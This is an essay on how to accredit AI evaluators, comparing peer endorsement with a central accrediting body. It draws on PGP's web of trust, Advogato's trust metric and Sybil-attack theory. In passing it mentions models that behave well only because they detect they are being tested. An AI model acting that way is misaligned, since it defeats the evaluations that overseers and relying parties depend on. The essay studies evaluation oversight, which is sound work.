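# Accrediting AI evaluators: peer endorsement or a central accrediting body

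## What it means to accredit an AI evaluator

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to do a specific kind of work. An official body usually makes this finding, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in the UK. AI evaluators, which test AI models or audit the safety practices of the companies that build them, might need accreditation. A voluntary White House accord and some state laws now give evaluators more work, and someone has to decide which of them are competent and impartial enough to do it.

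The arrangement has three layers. The developer, or lab, builds a model and makes claims about its safety. The evaluator examines the model or the company and reports a finding, which may be a certification, meaning a statement that a product, system or company meets some standard. The accrediting body examines the evaluator. It does not need to test models itself, but it has to know whether the evaluator can test them properly and whether anyone has improperly influenced the result. Relying parties are outside all three layers and act on the evaluator's findings without having taken part in the work. Examples include a regulator, a hospital buying a chatbot, and an insurer pricing a policy.

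The vocabulary is unsettled. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of people who check AI systems for a living, uses "certification" only for the qualifications of individual professionals. Several interviewees, mostly from fields such as finance, objected to loose use of "audit".

### Who the evaluators are

Few organisations evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on this work. METR, a nonprofit, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models, had 15 to 20. Transluce concentrates on the internal workings of models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Among the government institutes, the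 UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Commercial firms do some of this work too. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies sell AI assurance goods or services in the UK, about 80 of them specialists. If Brundage and colleagues' headcount is roughly right, very few of those firms can be working on frontier models. Developers sometimes act as evaluators too, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed the safety of the other's systems.

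Until recently, most evaluators had little more access to a model than an ordinary customer. In autumn 2026, developers began giving a few of them access close to an employee's, as embedded evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late to catch problems that arise while the company is already using it internally. Embedding relies on evaluators to protect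 the developer's secrets while still speaking up about problems they find.

### What an accreditor vouches for

To call an evaluator trustworthy is to make at least four separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

At its simplest, accreditation confirms that a report comes from the organisation named on it, and that this organisation is a real body distinct from the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that Google DeepMind does so frequently. Readers then cannot look into those evaluators' records.

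Competence is harder to establish. The practitioners who spoke to Groves and colleagues said the work requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, and doubted that any one person would have all three in depth. Competence therefore belongs to a team, and it is limited to particular areas. A group that can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may not know how to judge whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that the model runs on). In 2024 Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI (hiring people to attack its models and find flaws), pointed to the lack of a clear framework for deciding which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

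Independence means freedom from influence by the company under evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out the evaluators' own minimum, which is that frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. METR applies a broader test to its own staff, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of the staff's conflicts of interest would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator whose judgement is sound still fails this test if sensible people have reason to doubt it.

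The last claim is about good conduct over time. An accreditor can check competence and financial ties on a given day, but only a track record shows whether an evaluator keeps confidences, reports bad news and holds a friendly developer to the same standard as a hostile one. To vouch for conduct, someone has to inspect finished work and follow up on complaints, and someone has to have the power to withdraw accreditation.

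An evaluator can be skilled without being independent, and the consulting firm Accenture may be an example. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Anthropic's model Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Nine months later, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the firm as an embedded evaluator of Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and Accenture and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Faculty's people may be excellent testers, but a firm with a whole practice built around Claude would struggle to meet the rule against other significant business in the minimum conditions that the Forum published the same day, 18 September 2026. An academic with no ties to any lab and no experience of testing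 frontier models would have the opposite problem.

### Evaluators as interested parties

Accenture's position is unusual mainly in its scale. Almost every evaluator of frontier models depends on the developers for something.

The developer usually chooses who evaluates it, so it can choose a lenient evaluator. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key flaw in the leading proposals for licensed private verifiers, since under most of them the developer would both select and pay the organisation that certifies it. Brundage and colleagues describe current funding as a mixture of philanthropy and company fees, and Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small enough to depend heavily on a single client. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers,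 a specialist evaluator could hardly stay under such a limit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher one.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still have a reason to favor them. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but it still needs them to give it access to their models. Developers take part voluntarily and set most of the terms, so an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. It is difficult to know how often this happens, because softening a sentence leaves no evidence.

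Evaluators can also be tied to AI companies through jobs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who, halfway through an evaluation, gets a job offer from the company he is evaluating at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman objects that the Forum's written standard checks for current employment but not for pending offers. The real cases are less extreme. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit,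 and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

That defence has some force. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, but concede that a long one might exclude too many of the few qualified people. They suggest that recent lab employees could work on narrow parts of an audit without leading it. Auditors embedded in a company also form social ties, which rules on money or jobs would not address. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends.

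The evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman traces shared funders and staff who move steadily among AI companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one METR board member was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. His argument concerns structure and public legitimacy, and he does not show that any tie changed a finding. The ties still bear directly on whether evaluators can accredit one another, because an evaluator may be judging a rival for the same scarce access or a grantee of the same foundation.

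### Why outsiders cannot simply check

All of this matters more because relying parties mostly cannot inspect the work themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But according to METR, much of that material had more than one plausible reading, so the conclusion rests on judgement as well as facts, and readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement.

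Almost no one can repeat an evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that the lightest of their four grades of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a customer who could afford that would still need the developer's permission. Outsiders can't check the published report against an agreed standard for a rigorous audit either, because none exists. Groves and colleagues found that companies choosing an assurance provider have little evidence of its quality. Insurers similarly lack a trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risks, according to an article in Fortune (2026).

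### Two answers

If relying parties cannot judge evaluators themselves, they must trust someone else's judgment. Evaluators and developers could, for example, vouch for one another through endorsements, which are public statements that a named party is reliable for a stated purpose.

Practitioners are best placed to judge other evaluators' work. An official can confirm that an evaluator has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it takes a practitioner to see that the testers gave up too early, or that the model behaved well only because it had detected the test. Most expertise in frontier safety is still inside the companies that build the models, as the Fortune article observed, so a system that excludes them loses much of the available knowledge. Peers can also keep up with AI capabilities, which change over months, while formal standards change over years. A peer can revise an opinion the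 day a method stops working. A network of endorsements also has no single office for a developer to capture or a government to close. Elon Musk took the idea of peer review further in September 2026, when he suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models.

The alternative is a central accrediting body, which can do things that peers can't. It can demand an evaluator's unredacted report and working notes, which a peer can only request. It can also withdraw a careless evaluator's accreditation, and the evaluator then loses the work that depends on it. A peer can only withhold praise, and may be reluctant to do even that to a friend, a funder or a future employer. A central body can also be accountable to the public, because its rules are published and someone can be blamed when they fail. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke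 accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They want private organisations to carry out the audits because governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which such a body would oversee, co-wrote the paper. Their support counts somewhat in the proposal's favour, though established evaluators may also gain from a licence that newcomers find hard to get.

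Peer endorsement and central accreditation each have a weakness. Peers need a reason to criticise one another, and a reputation for candour may not be enough. A central body needs its own experts, but the field has only a few hundred specialists, so it would have to hire from the organisations it inspects or do without. The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed called for accreditation but disagreed about who should grant it, and some doubted that credentials would improve the work.

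Much also depends on whether "single body" means one per country, one per field or one for the whole world. UKAS is a national body that accredits organisations in many different trades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board covers a single field, overseeing the auditors of companies listed in the United States but not other kinds of inspector. Only a worldwide body would stop evaluators from seeking accreditation wherever the rules are easiest, but it would also have the most trouble getting access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that Chinese law requires security assessments and government approval before important data leaves the country, and American rules can block access in the other direction.

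## PGP: users vouching for one another's keys

The encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) was an early, large trial of peer endorsement. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote it so that ordinary people could keep their email private. By version 2.0, released in September 1992, users could vouch for one another's encryption keys without any central authority. They vouched only that a particular key belonged to a particular person.

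### The false key

PGP uses public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key and a related secret key. Alice publishes her public key, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message that only her secret key can decrypt. She can also sign a message with her secret key, and anyone who has her public key can check the signature.

A sender and recipient don't have to meet beforehand, but the sender has to know that the key labelled "Alice" is hers. Zimmermann (1994), in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, gives an example in which Charlie breaks into the bulletin board where Alice posted her key and replaces it with one he made under her name. When a sender encrypts a letter with the false key, Charlie can read it, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and send it on, so that nobody suspects anything. He can also sign messages as Alice, since everyone now checks her signatures against his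 key.

Zimmermann's solution is to have an introducer vouch for a key. David, who knows Alice and has a good copy of her key, signs it with his own secret key. A sender who already has David's real key and trusts him to be careful can check that signature and accept Alice's key. Zimmermann saw that one widely trusted signer, a certifying authority, could do this for everybody, and he thought this suited companies and governments. But he described PGP as a tool for people who prefer to handle their own security, and he preferred that private users rely on friends to vouch for keys.

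He asked more of signers than of ordinary users. A user can rely on a key because trusted introducers have signed it, but should not sign it for that reason alone. A signer should know first-hand whose key it is, preferably by getting it directly from the owner, because other people will rely on the signature.

Someone who signs a PGP key vouches only for who owns it. Zimmermann points out that people can sign a sociopath's key without risking their own credibility, as long as the key really is the sociopath's. An accreditor of AI evaluators has to vouch for much more than identity.

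### Valid keys and trusted signers

PGP distinguishes between a valid key and a trusted owner. A key is valid if it belongs to the person named on it, and its owner is trusted if the user relies on that person to sign other people's keys. The software can work out validity from the signatures, but only the user can decide whom to trust. In Zimmermann's version, the user rates each key owner as unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or completely trusted, and the rating should reflect the owner's competence at checking keys as well as their honesty. Zimmermann gives the example of a friend who never lies but gullibly believes the President, where trusting the friend is no reason to trust the President.

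In PGP, each user starts from their own key, the trust anchor, and chooses introducers, the people whose signatures on other keys they will trust. So two users with the same keys and signatures can reach different conclusions about which keys are valid. This is fine for private letters, but it would be awkward for a regulator and an insurer who need to agree on whether an evaluator is reliable, because PGP has no procedure for resolving such disagreements.

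The software then applies a rule for accepting keys. In 1994, PGP counted two marginally trusted signatures as equal to one fully trusted signature, though users could change this. GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, is stricter by default. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains that GnuPG accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. The path of signatures back to the user must also be at most five steps long.

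Suppose Alice has personally checked and signed the keys of Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin. She trusts Bob fully as a signer and the other three marginally.

| Key | Who has signed it | Result for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's | Bob | Valid, with one fully trusted signer |
| Grace's | Carol and Dan | Not valid, with only two marginal signers |
| Grace's, a week later | Carol, Dan and Erin | Valid, with three marginal signers |
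| Henry's | Grace | Not valid, because Alice has not rated Grace as a signer |
| Henry's, after Alice rates Grace as fully trusted | Grace | Valid, three steps from Alice |

Alice knew that Grace's key was genuine before she knew whether Grace was careful about signing keys, so at first she did not accept Henry's key on Grace's signature. Henry's key is three steps from Alice, through Carol and Grace. If Alice went on to trust Henry fully, and then the next person in the chain, the chain could grow by two more keys. The key after that would be six steps away and would not be accepted, however much Alice trusted everyone before it.

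A careless signer risks little under this system. Alice can stop trusting Carol, but PGP keeps Alice's ratings confidential and removes them when she passes on a key, so Carol may never find out and Alice's friends get no warning. Withdrawing a stolen key is also hard. Zimmermann admits that PGP has no central list of compromised keys, so the owner has to issue a revocation certificate and hope that everyone hears about it. In his 1994 version, an owner who had lost the secret key could not issue a revocation certificate.

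### What three signatures are worth

The rule of three marginal signers assumes that the signers err independently. Suppose each signer, when shown a false key, signs it 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will sign it in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Together they are then slightly more reliable than one signer who errs 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the three share one source of error, such as a forged passport they all relied on. GnuPG still counts three signatures, but whenever one is wrong, all are wrong. The false key then gets through in 20 per cent of cases, 25 times as often as it would if their errors were independent.

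Three signatures also lose much of their value when the signers' errors only partly overlap. If a shared cause fools all three signers 10 per cent of the time, and separate mistakes bring each signer's error rate to 20 per cent, all three are wrong in slightly over 10 per cent of cases. AI evaluators with the same funders, or with staff who learned to test models at the same lab, may well share errors in this way, and counting their endorsements would not reveal it.

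The three signers may even be one person. Philip Jägenstedt, a PGP user, wanted to force an attacker to deceive several people, so he suggested giving every key in the world marginal trust and requiring a set number of signatures. *How to find and verify a trust path?* (Jägenstedt, 2013) quotes the reply from Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a PGP developer, that one person can hold many keys and sign with all of them. This is a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence by creating many seemingly separate members. Later researchers obtained formal results on how far a network can resist it.

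PGP has a partial defence, because the false identities count only if the user has rated them as trusted. In *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) consider a large attack of this kind unlikely because few people would manually rate strangers as trusted. I think the defence is sound, but it works only while users do the rating themselves, which is the work Jägenstedt was trying to avoid.

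### Maurer's model

Ueli Maurer, a cryptographer at ETH Zurich, worked out the effect of overlapping signatures formally. Maurer, in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996), starts from what Alice believes and what other people have signed. She may believe that her copy of X's key is authentic, written Aut(A,X), and that X is trustworthy at some level i, written Trust(A,X,i). She may also hold a certificate from X for Y's key, Cert(X,Y), or a recommendation from X that Y is trustworthy, Rec(X,Y,i). Two rules let her draw conclusions, with the arrow meaning "therefore":

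Aut(A,X) and Trust(A,X,1) and Cert(X,Y) → Aut(A,Y)

Aut(A,X) and Trust(A,X,i+1) and Rec(X,Y,i) → Trust(A,Y,i)

Under Maurer's first rule, Alice accepts Y's key if she has X's real key, trusts X to sign keys, and holds X's signature on Y's key. The second rule covers trust in other people's judgement, which has levels. Level 1 means relying on someone to sign keys, level 2 means relying on them to recommend signers, and so on. PGP uses only the first rule and leaves users to decide whom to trust. Accrediting an evaluator is closer to the second rule, because the accreditor recommends someone else's judgement. Maurer expected trust to fade quickly along a chain of recommendations and thought a reasonable system would use only a few levels.

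The rules also block a circular kind of vouching. Suppose Alice has X's real key and trusts Y, but has Y's key only because X signed it. If she then receives a recommendation of X signed with that key, she cannot use it, because a dishonest X could have forged both Y's key and the recommendation.

Maurer then attaches probabilities to Alice's starting beliefs and to the certificates. Her confidence in a conclusion is the probability that she can derive it from the ones that hold. In one of his examples, Alice is 0.9 confident that she has X's real key and 0.7 confident in X as a signer, and X's certificate for Bob's key has a value of 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.504. A separate path through Y gives 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.612. At least one path holds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.612), or about 0.808.

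If both paths instead lead to a third person, Z, and only Z has signed Bob's key, Alice also needs Z to be trustworthy (0.7) and Z's certificate to be right (0.95). Her confidence drops to 0.808 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.537, because both paths now depend on Z.

Mutual signatures add little confidence. When X and Y sign each other's keys in the example with two separate paths, Alice's confidence in Bob's key rises only from 0.808 to 0.828. A third path through someone unconnected to either of them, with values of 0.8 at each stage, raises it to 0.906. Maurer chose the numbers for illustration, and in practice nobody knows them this precisely. His model can also represent signers who are likely to fail together because they belong to the same organisation, but somebody has to find out that such links exist, and a full description of them grows exponentially with the number of people.

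### The network that users built

Ulrich and colleagues examined a December 2009 snapshot of the public keyservers, the online directories where users publish their keys. Of about 2.7 million keys, only 325,410, or 12 per cent, were valid and had given or received a valid signature. The largest group in which every key could reach every other through a chain of signatures had about 45,000 members, under 2 per cent of all the keys. The servers never delete anything, so abandoned keys probably make both percentages lower than they would be for active users alone.

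Even inside the large group, the average distance from one key to the others was mostly between four and seven steps, compared with GnuPG's limit of five. Many keys had only one or two signatures, too few for the rule of three marginal signers, so their owners depended on a single path of fully trusted people. These figures set an upper limit on how well users could verify keys, because the researchers could see who had signed which key but not whom anyone trusted.

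Some central signers appeared in the network anyway. The German publisher Heise ran a service that had signed 23,813 keys, and Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from such an authority because it would connect them to many others at once. PGP users could ignore Heise, an important difference from a compulsory accreditor, but few had enough well-connected friends to do without such services.

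Many people could not use PGP. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 participants 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted, according to a summary by Sheng and colleagues. Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface, while the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel, whose view Sheng and colleagues also report, blamed PGP's whole model of certifying keys. The study was too small to settle the matter, and its main task did not measure how well people judge who can be trusted to sign keys. If Garfinkel is right, though, a better interface would not have helped much, because users would still have had to decide whose signatures to trust.

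### The 2019 keyserver attack

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of Gillmor and Robert Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's FAQ. One key ended up with nearly 150,000 signatures, according to Decipher's *OpenPGP Certificate Attack Worries Experts*. The keys grew from tens of kilobytes to tens of megabytes (Neal, 2019), and Hansen warned that importing one would probably break the user's software in ways that were hard to diagnose.

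The attackers did not need anyone to believe the signatures. The keyservers let anybody add a signature to another person's key without the owner's consent, and they sent every signature to anyone who requested the key. Zimmermann's guide had recommended a safer custom, in which the signer returned the signed key to its owner, who could then publish it.

Developers had known about the weakness for years. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor recalled that someone had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer, more than a year earlier, and that tools for this kind of abuse already existed. Proposals for a better system had not been realized. Neal thought the servers needed a new architecture to stop the flooding.

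GnuPG's developers therefore changed their own software. Version 2.2.17, released on 9 July 2019, ignores by default all signatures on keys that come from keyservers, according to the GnuPG announcement. Koch conceded in his note on the change, reproduced in an Arch Linux software commit (2019), that people could no longer use the keyservers to fetch keys for the web of trust. Users could restore the old behaviour or exchange signatures by other means, but the main public channel for endorsements no longer worked by default. Schwartz (2019), in *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, complained that the change had broken the tool that installs software on Arch Linux, a free operating system that still relied on those signatures.

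### Debian's keyring

Debian, a volunteer project that produces another free operating system, still uses signed keys to admit members. An applicant normally needs signatures from at least two existing members, or one for the lesser role of Debian Maintainer. *Key Signing and The Identity Problem* (2005) describes the usual check, in which the signer compares the photo on the applicant's ID with their face and the name on the ID with the name on the key. Debian now also accepts endorsements of a key from several members in place of signatures, and sometimes allows pseudonyms.

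Debian has advantages that PGP users in general lacked. Its members agree on a starting point, the existing membership, and an applicant can usually arrange to meet a member. The project also keeps an official keyring, a central collection of its members' keys that records who belongs. Peers vouch for an applicant's identity, and the project adds the new member's key to the keyring as part of admission.

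Debian judges competence separately from identity. According to its *Applying to Become a Member*, applicants must already have contributed for some time. They also need an advocate, an existing developer who has worked with them over the past months and believes they can contribute successfully. An Application Manager then takes them through the rest of the process. Both the advocate and the person who checks a passport are peer endorsers, but only the advocate has seen the applicant's work.

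In 1999 a participant on Debian's mailing list proposed that anyone with perhaps ten signatures on their key should qualify for the team that vetted new maintainers, on the theory that more signatures meant more trust from the community. Another participant called this a bad idea, because a signer vouches only that someone has a claim to the name on the key. Debian has kept key checks separate from the rest of its vetting. In an application that closed in March 2025, they were a separate requirement with their own approval (Debian, *Key consistency checks*, 2025).

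## Advogato: programmers rating one another's skill

Debian asks an experienced developer to vouch for an applicant's work, while Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999, asked all its members to assess one another. Raph Levien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, built the site as part of his doctoral research. Linux Today's *Advogato even better than Slashdot* describes it as heavily inspired by PGP. PGP users vouch only for who owns a key, but Advogato's members vouched for one another's skill as programmers, which is closer to what an accreditor of AI evaluators would have to do.

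Any member could certify another as an Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. The site used these certifications to calculate an official level for each account, which it published. Accounts without a level could not post articles to the front page. Ruderman (2004) notes in *A comparison of two trust metrics* that the levels also helped project owners decide how far to trust code from a stranger. Levien (2002) explains in *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* that certifications were the only input to the calculation, so the site's software never examined anyone's code.

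### Trust as a limited supply

An attacker can open a thousand accounts and have them all certify one another as Masters. Levien's answer was to treat trust as a limited supply that flows outwards from a few known people, called the seed. Levien and Leighton, in *Advogato Trust Metric*, list four seed accounts, one of them Levien's own. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The software counts how many certifications separate each member from the seed, and gives each member a capacity that shrinks with distance. Ruderman reports capacities of 800 for the seed, 200 for members one or two steps away, and 50 at three steps.
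2. A member whom the flow reaches keeps one unit of it, and that unit is what makes the member accepted.
3. The member can pass on the rest, up to their capacity minus one, to people they have certified.
4. The software looks for the flow that delivers a unit to as many people as possible. Mathematicians call this a maximum-flow problem, and fast methods for solving it are well known.

The site ran the calculation three times, first using only Master certifications, then Master and Journeyer certifications, and finally all certifications. Each member received the highest level at which the flow reached them.

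Suppose Sam is the seed, and capacities are 7 for Sam, 3 one step away from him, 2 at two steps and 1 at three. Ben is honest, but Mallory has fooled him into certifying her. She has also created 100 fake accounts.

| Member | Capacity | Has certified | Keeps | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 7 | Ann and Ben | 1 | 6 |
| Ann | 3 | Cat and Dev | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | Mallory | 1 | 2 |
| Cat | 2 | Nobody | 1 | 0 |
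| Dev | 2 | Nobody | 1 | 0 |
| Mallory | 2 | 100 fake accounts | 1 | 1 |
| One fake account | 1 | Nobody | 1 | 0 |
| The other 99 | 1 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Seven accounts get in, and two of them are bad. Mallory could create a million more accounts without getting more bad accounts in, because every unit that reaches her side must pass through Ben, who has only two to give. She would do no better if Ben certified the fake accounts directly.

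The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Levien calls honest members who have certified bad ones "confused". Trust can reach the bad accounts only through confused members, so the number of bad accounts admitted is at most the total of the confused members' capacities after subtracting one from each. With Advogato's real capacities, one confused member three steps from the seed could let in at most 49 bad accounts, and one next to the seed at most 199.

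Rules that judge each candidate separately don't limit how many fakes can be accepted. Three careless signers can sign any number of false PGP keys, and each key passes the test on its own. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) limits the number by judging all candidates at once, so that fakes compete with one another for the same units.

Honest newcomers compete for those units too. If Ben also certifies two good programmers whom nobody else knows, three people need his two units, so one misses out, possibly one of the programmers. Levien accepts that, under his method, a new certification can cause an existing member to lose their place, although the total number accepted never falls.

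Ruderman, then a student, found a gap in the security proof. The limit on bad accounts uses capacities after the attack, which an attacker can raise. In his example, an attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each, for a total of 800 by Levien's measure. The well-placed member certifies one of the attacker's accounts, which certifies the 400 distant members. This brings them much closer to the seed, so their capacities rise to 25, and the limit on bad accounts rises to 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999. Few attacks would reach that figure, since the well-placed member can pass on only 399 units and the rest would have to arrive by other routes. But the guarantee is much weaker than it looked. A reader objected that an attacker might not be able to choose whom confused members certify. Ruderman replied in the comments on his post *The Advogato trust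 metric is not attack-resistant* that the attacker could solve this by routing the certifications through their own account, which would at most quadruple the total capacity of the members they need to fool.

### How the site fared

Advogato attracted very little spam or trolling. Levien reports that it had more than 1,000 active members after about 18 months, and that qualified people were routinely certified within an hour of joining. He calls the evidence anecdotal. It is also mainly evidence about vandalism. A site can be free of spam and still have inaccurate skill ratings, and Levien did not compare the ratings with the quality of anyone's code.

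The ratings appear to have been unreliable. Someone opened a fake account called "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Ruderman counted 288 members who had certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site. One of them wrote that he was fairly sure the account was not Stallman's, but had certified it anyway because Stallman deserved the credit. Levien's limit does not protect against this because it assumes that few members are confused.

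Ruderman describes social pressure both to certify carefully and to inflate ratings. Certifications were public, so a careless member risked being called a weak point in the system, though a bad certification led to some embarrassment at most. Members also felt pressure to rate friends as Masters when they deserved only Apprentice. The site later used certifications to decide whose diaries to show each reader, which gave people a reason to certify entertaining writers.

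Luke Leighton, another developer, complained that a single trusted Master could create another Master, and proposed requiring more than one certification at each level. *Bowling Alone and Trust Decline in Social Network Sites* (Massa, Salvetti and Tomasoni, 2009) followed the site over four years as it grew from 300 users to almost 6,500, and found that the average level of trust declined. Members may have become stricter, or they may have known less about the people they were rating. The site closed in 2016.

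### Why the web needs a starting point

Levien worried that a seed fixed in the software gave a few people a special position, though he said it had caused no trouble in practice. Two theoretical results show why he needed a starting point.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether computers that know nothing about one another can tell without a central authority that two identities belong to different parties. They can test each newcomer directly, for example by setting a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. But a party with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten newcomers, and if the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number.

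Vouching makes matters worse. If everyone accepts a newcomer for whom three accepted members vouch, three dishonest members can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. If honest members run their checks at different times, even one attacker with minimal resources can show a different identity to each group of three, and so get 20 identities accepted in a network with 60 honest members. Douceur names PGP's web of trust as an example of this kind of system. He concludes that vouching is safe only under conditions that no large network meets, including that everyone has nearly equal resources and runs their checks at the same time.

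The authority that prevents this can be implicit. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies computers by their internet addresses, and so depends on whoever assigns those addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that he offers no method for an authority to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied rules that turn endorsements into scores. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on who the members are. No symmetric rule can resist fake accounts. An attacker can copy the whole network using fakes, with one fake in the same position as the most respected member. Because the copy has the same pattern as the original, the rule must give that fake the top score too. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, presents a stronger version, in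 which no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker may add only one fake account. PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, does not resist fake accounts in its symmetric form.

Rules that measure trust from a chosen starting member can resist attackers who create fake members. An attacker can copy the starting member's endorsements but can't make the rule start from the copy. One such rule, PathRank, scores members by the length of their shortest path from the start. An attacker can't use fake members to raise their own PathRank score or to overtake anyone who ranked above them. The drawback is that PathRank ignores some evidence, since a tenth endorsement adds nothing unless it shortens the path.

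These guarantees apply to each account separately. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a rule calculates the maximum flow to each account independently, an attacker can still gain without limit by collecting a modest score on each of many accounts. Advogato avoided this by making all the accounts share one flow.

A robust web of trust therefore has a trust anchor that somebody has to choose. This doesn't prove that a field needs a central accrediting body, because each relying party could choose its own anchor, as PGP users do. Relying parties with different anchors might reach different verdicts on the same evaluator, though. If everyone needs the same verdict, they need the same anchor, and whoever chooses it has some of the power of a central accreditor.

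### When the candidates are also the judges

Even without fake accounts, members may have reasons to rate one another dishonestly. If a developer has one place for an outside evaluator and asks the evaluators to choose among themselves, each can improve its chances by withholding support from its strongest rival. Economists and computer scientists have looked for impartial rules, under which no member's vote can affect whether that member is selected.

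*Sum of Us*, a 2011 paper by Noga Alon and colleagues, studied how to fill a fixed number of places when members can each endorse as many others as they like. It judged a selection rule by comparing its winners' total endorsements with the highest total possible for that number of places. No impartial rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee even a tiny fraction of that highest total.

An example with two evaluators shows why. Ada and Bo endorse each other, and the rule gives the only place to Ada. If Bo then withdraws his endorsement, he still loses, because his vote cannot change his own result. But Ada now has no endorsements and Bo has one, so the only candidate with any support does not get the place.

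Alon and colleagues did better by using random assignment. For a single place, their method randomly assigns each member to one of two groups, and one group votes on the other. Voters cannot win, so they have no reason to vote against a rival. The most popular candidate has a one-in-two chance of being in the group that can win, and each of that candidate's supporters then has a one-in-two chance of being in the group that votes. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many endorsements as the most popular candidate, so if the favourite has eight, the guaranteed average is only two. In 2014 Felix Fischer and Max Klimm raised the guarantee to a half, which is the best possible for one place. The share of endorsements lost to impartiality shrinks towards zero as the number of places grows, so it is much smaller when choosing a hundred reviewers than when choosing one.

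Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin considered a simpler ballot in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, published in 2013. Each member nominates exactly one other, and one member wins. They proved that every impartial rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes reject a candidate whom all the others nominated, sometimes select a candidate whom nobody nominated, or both.

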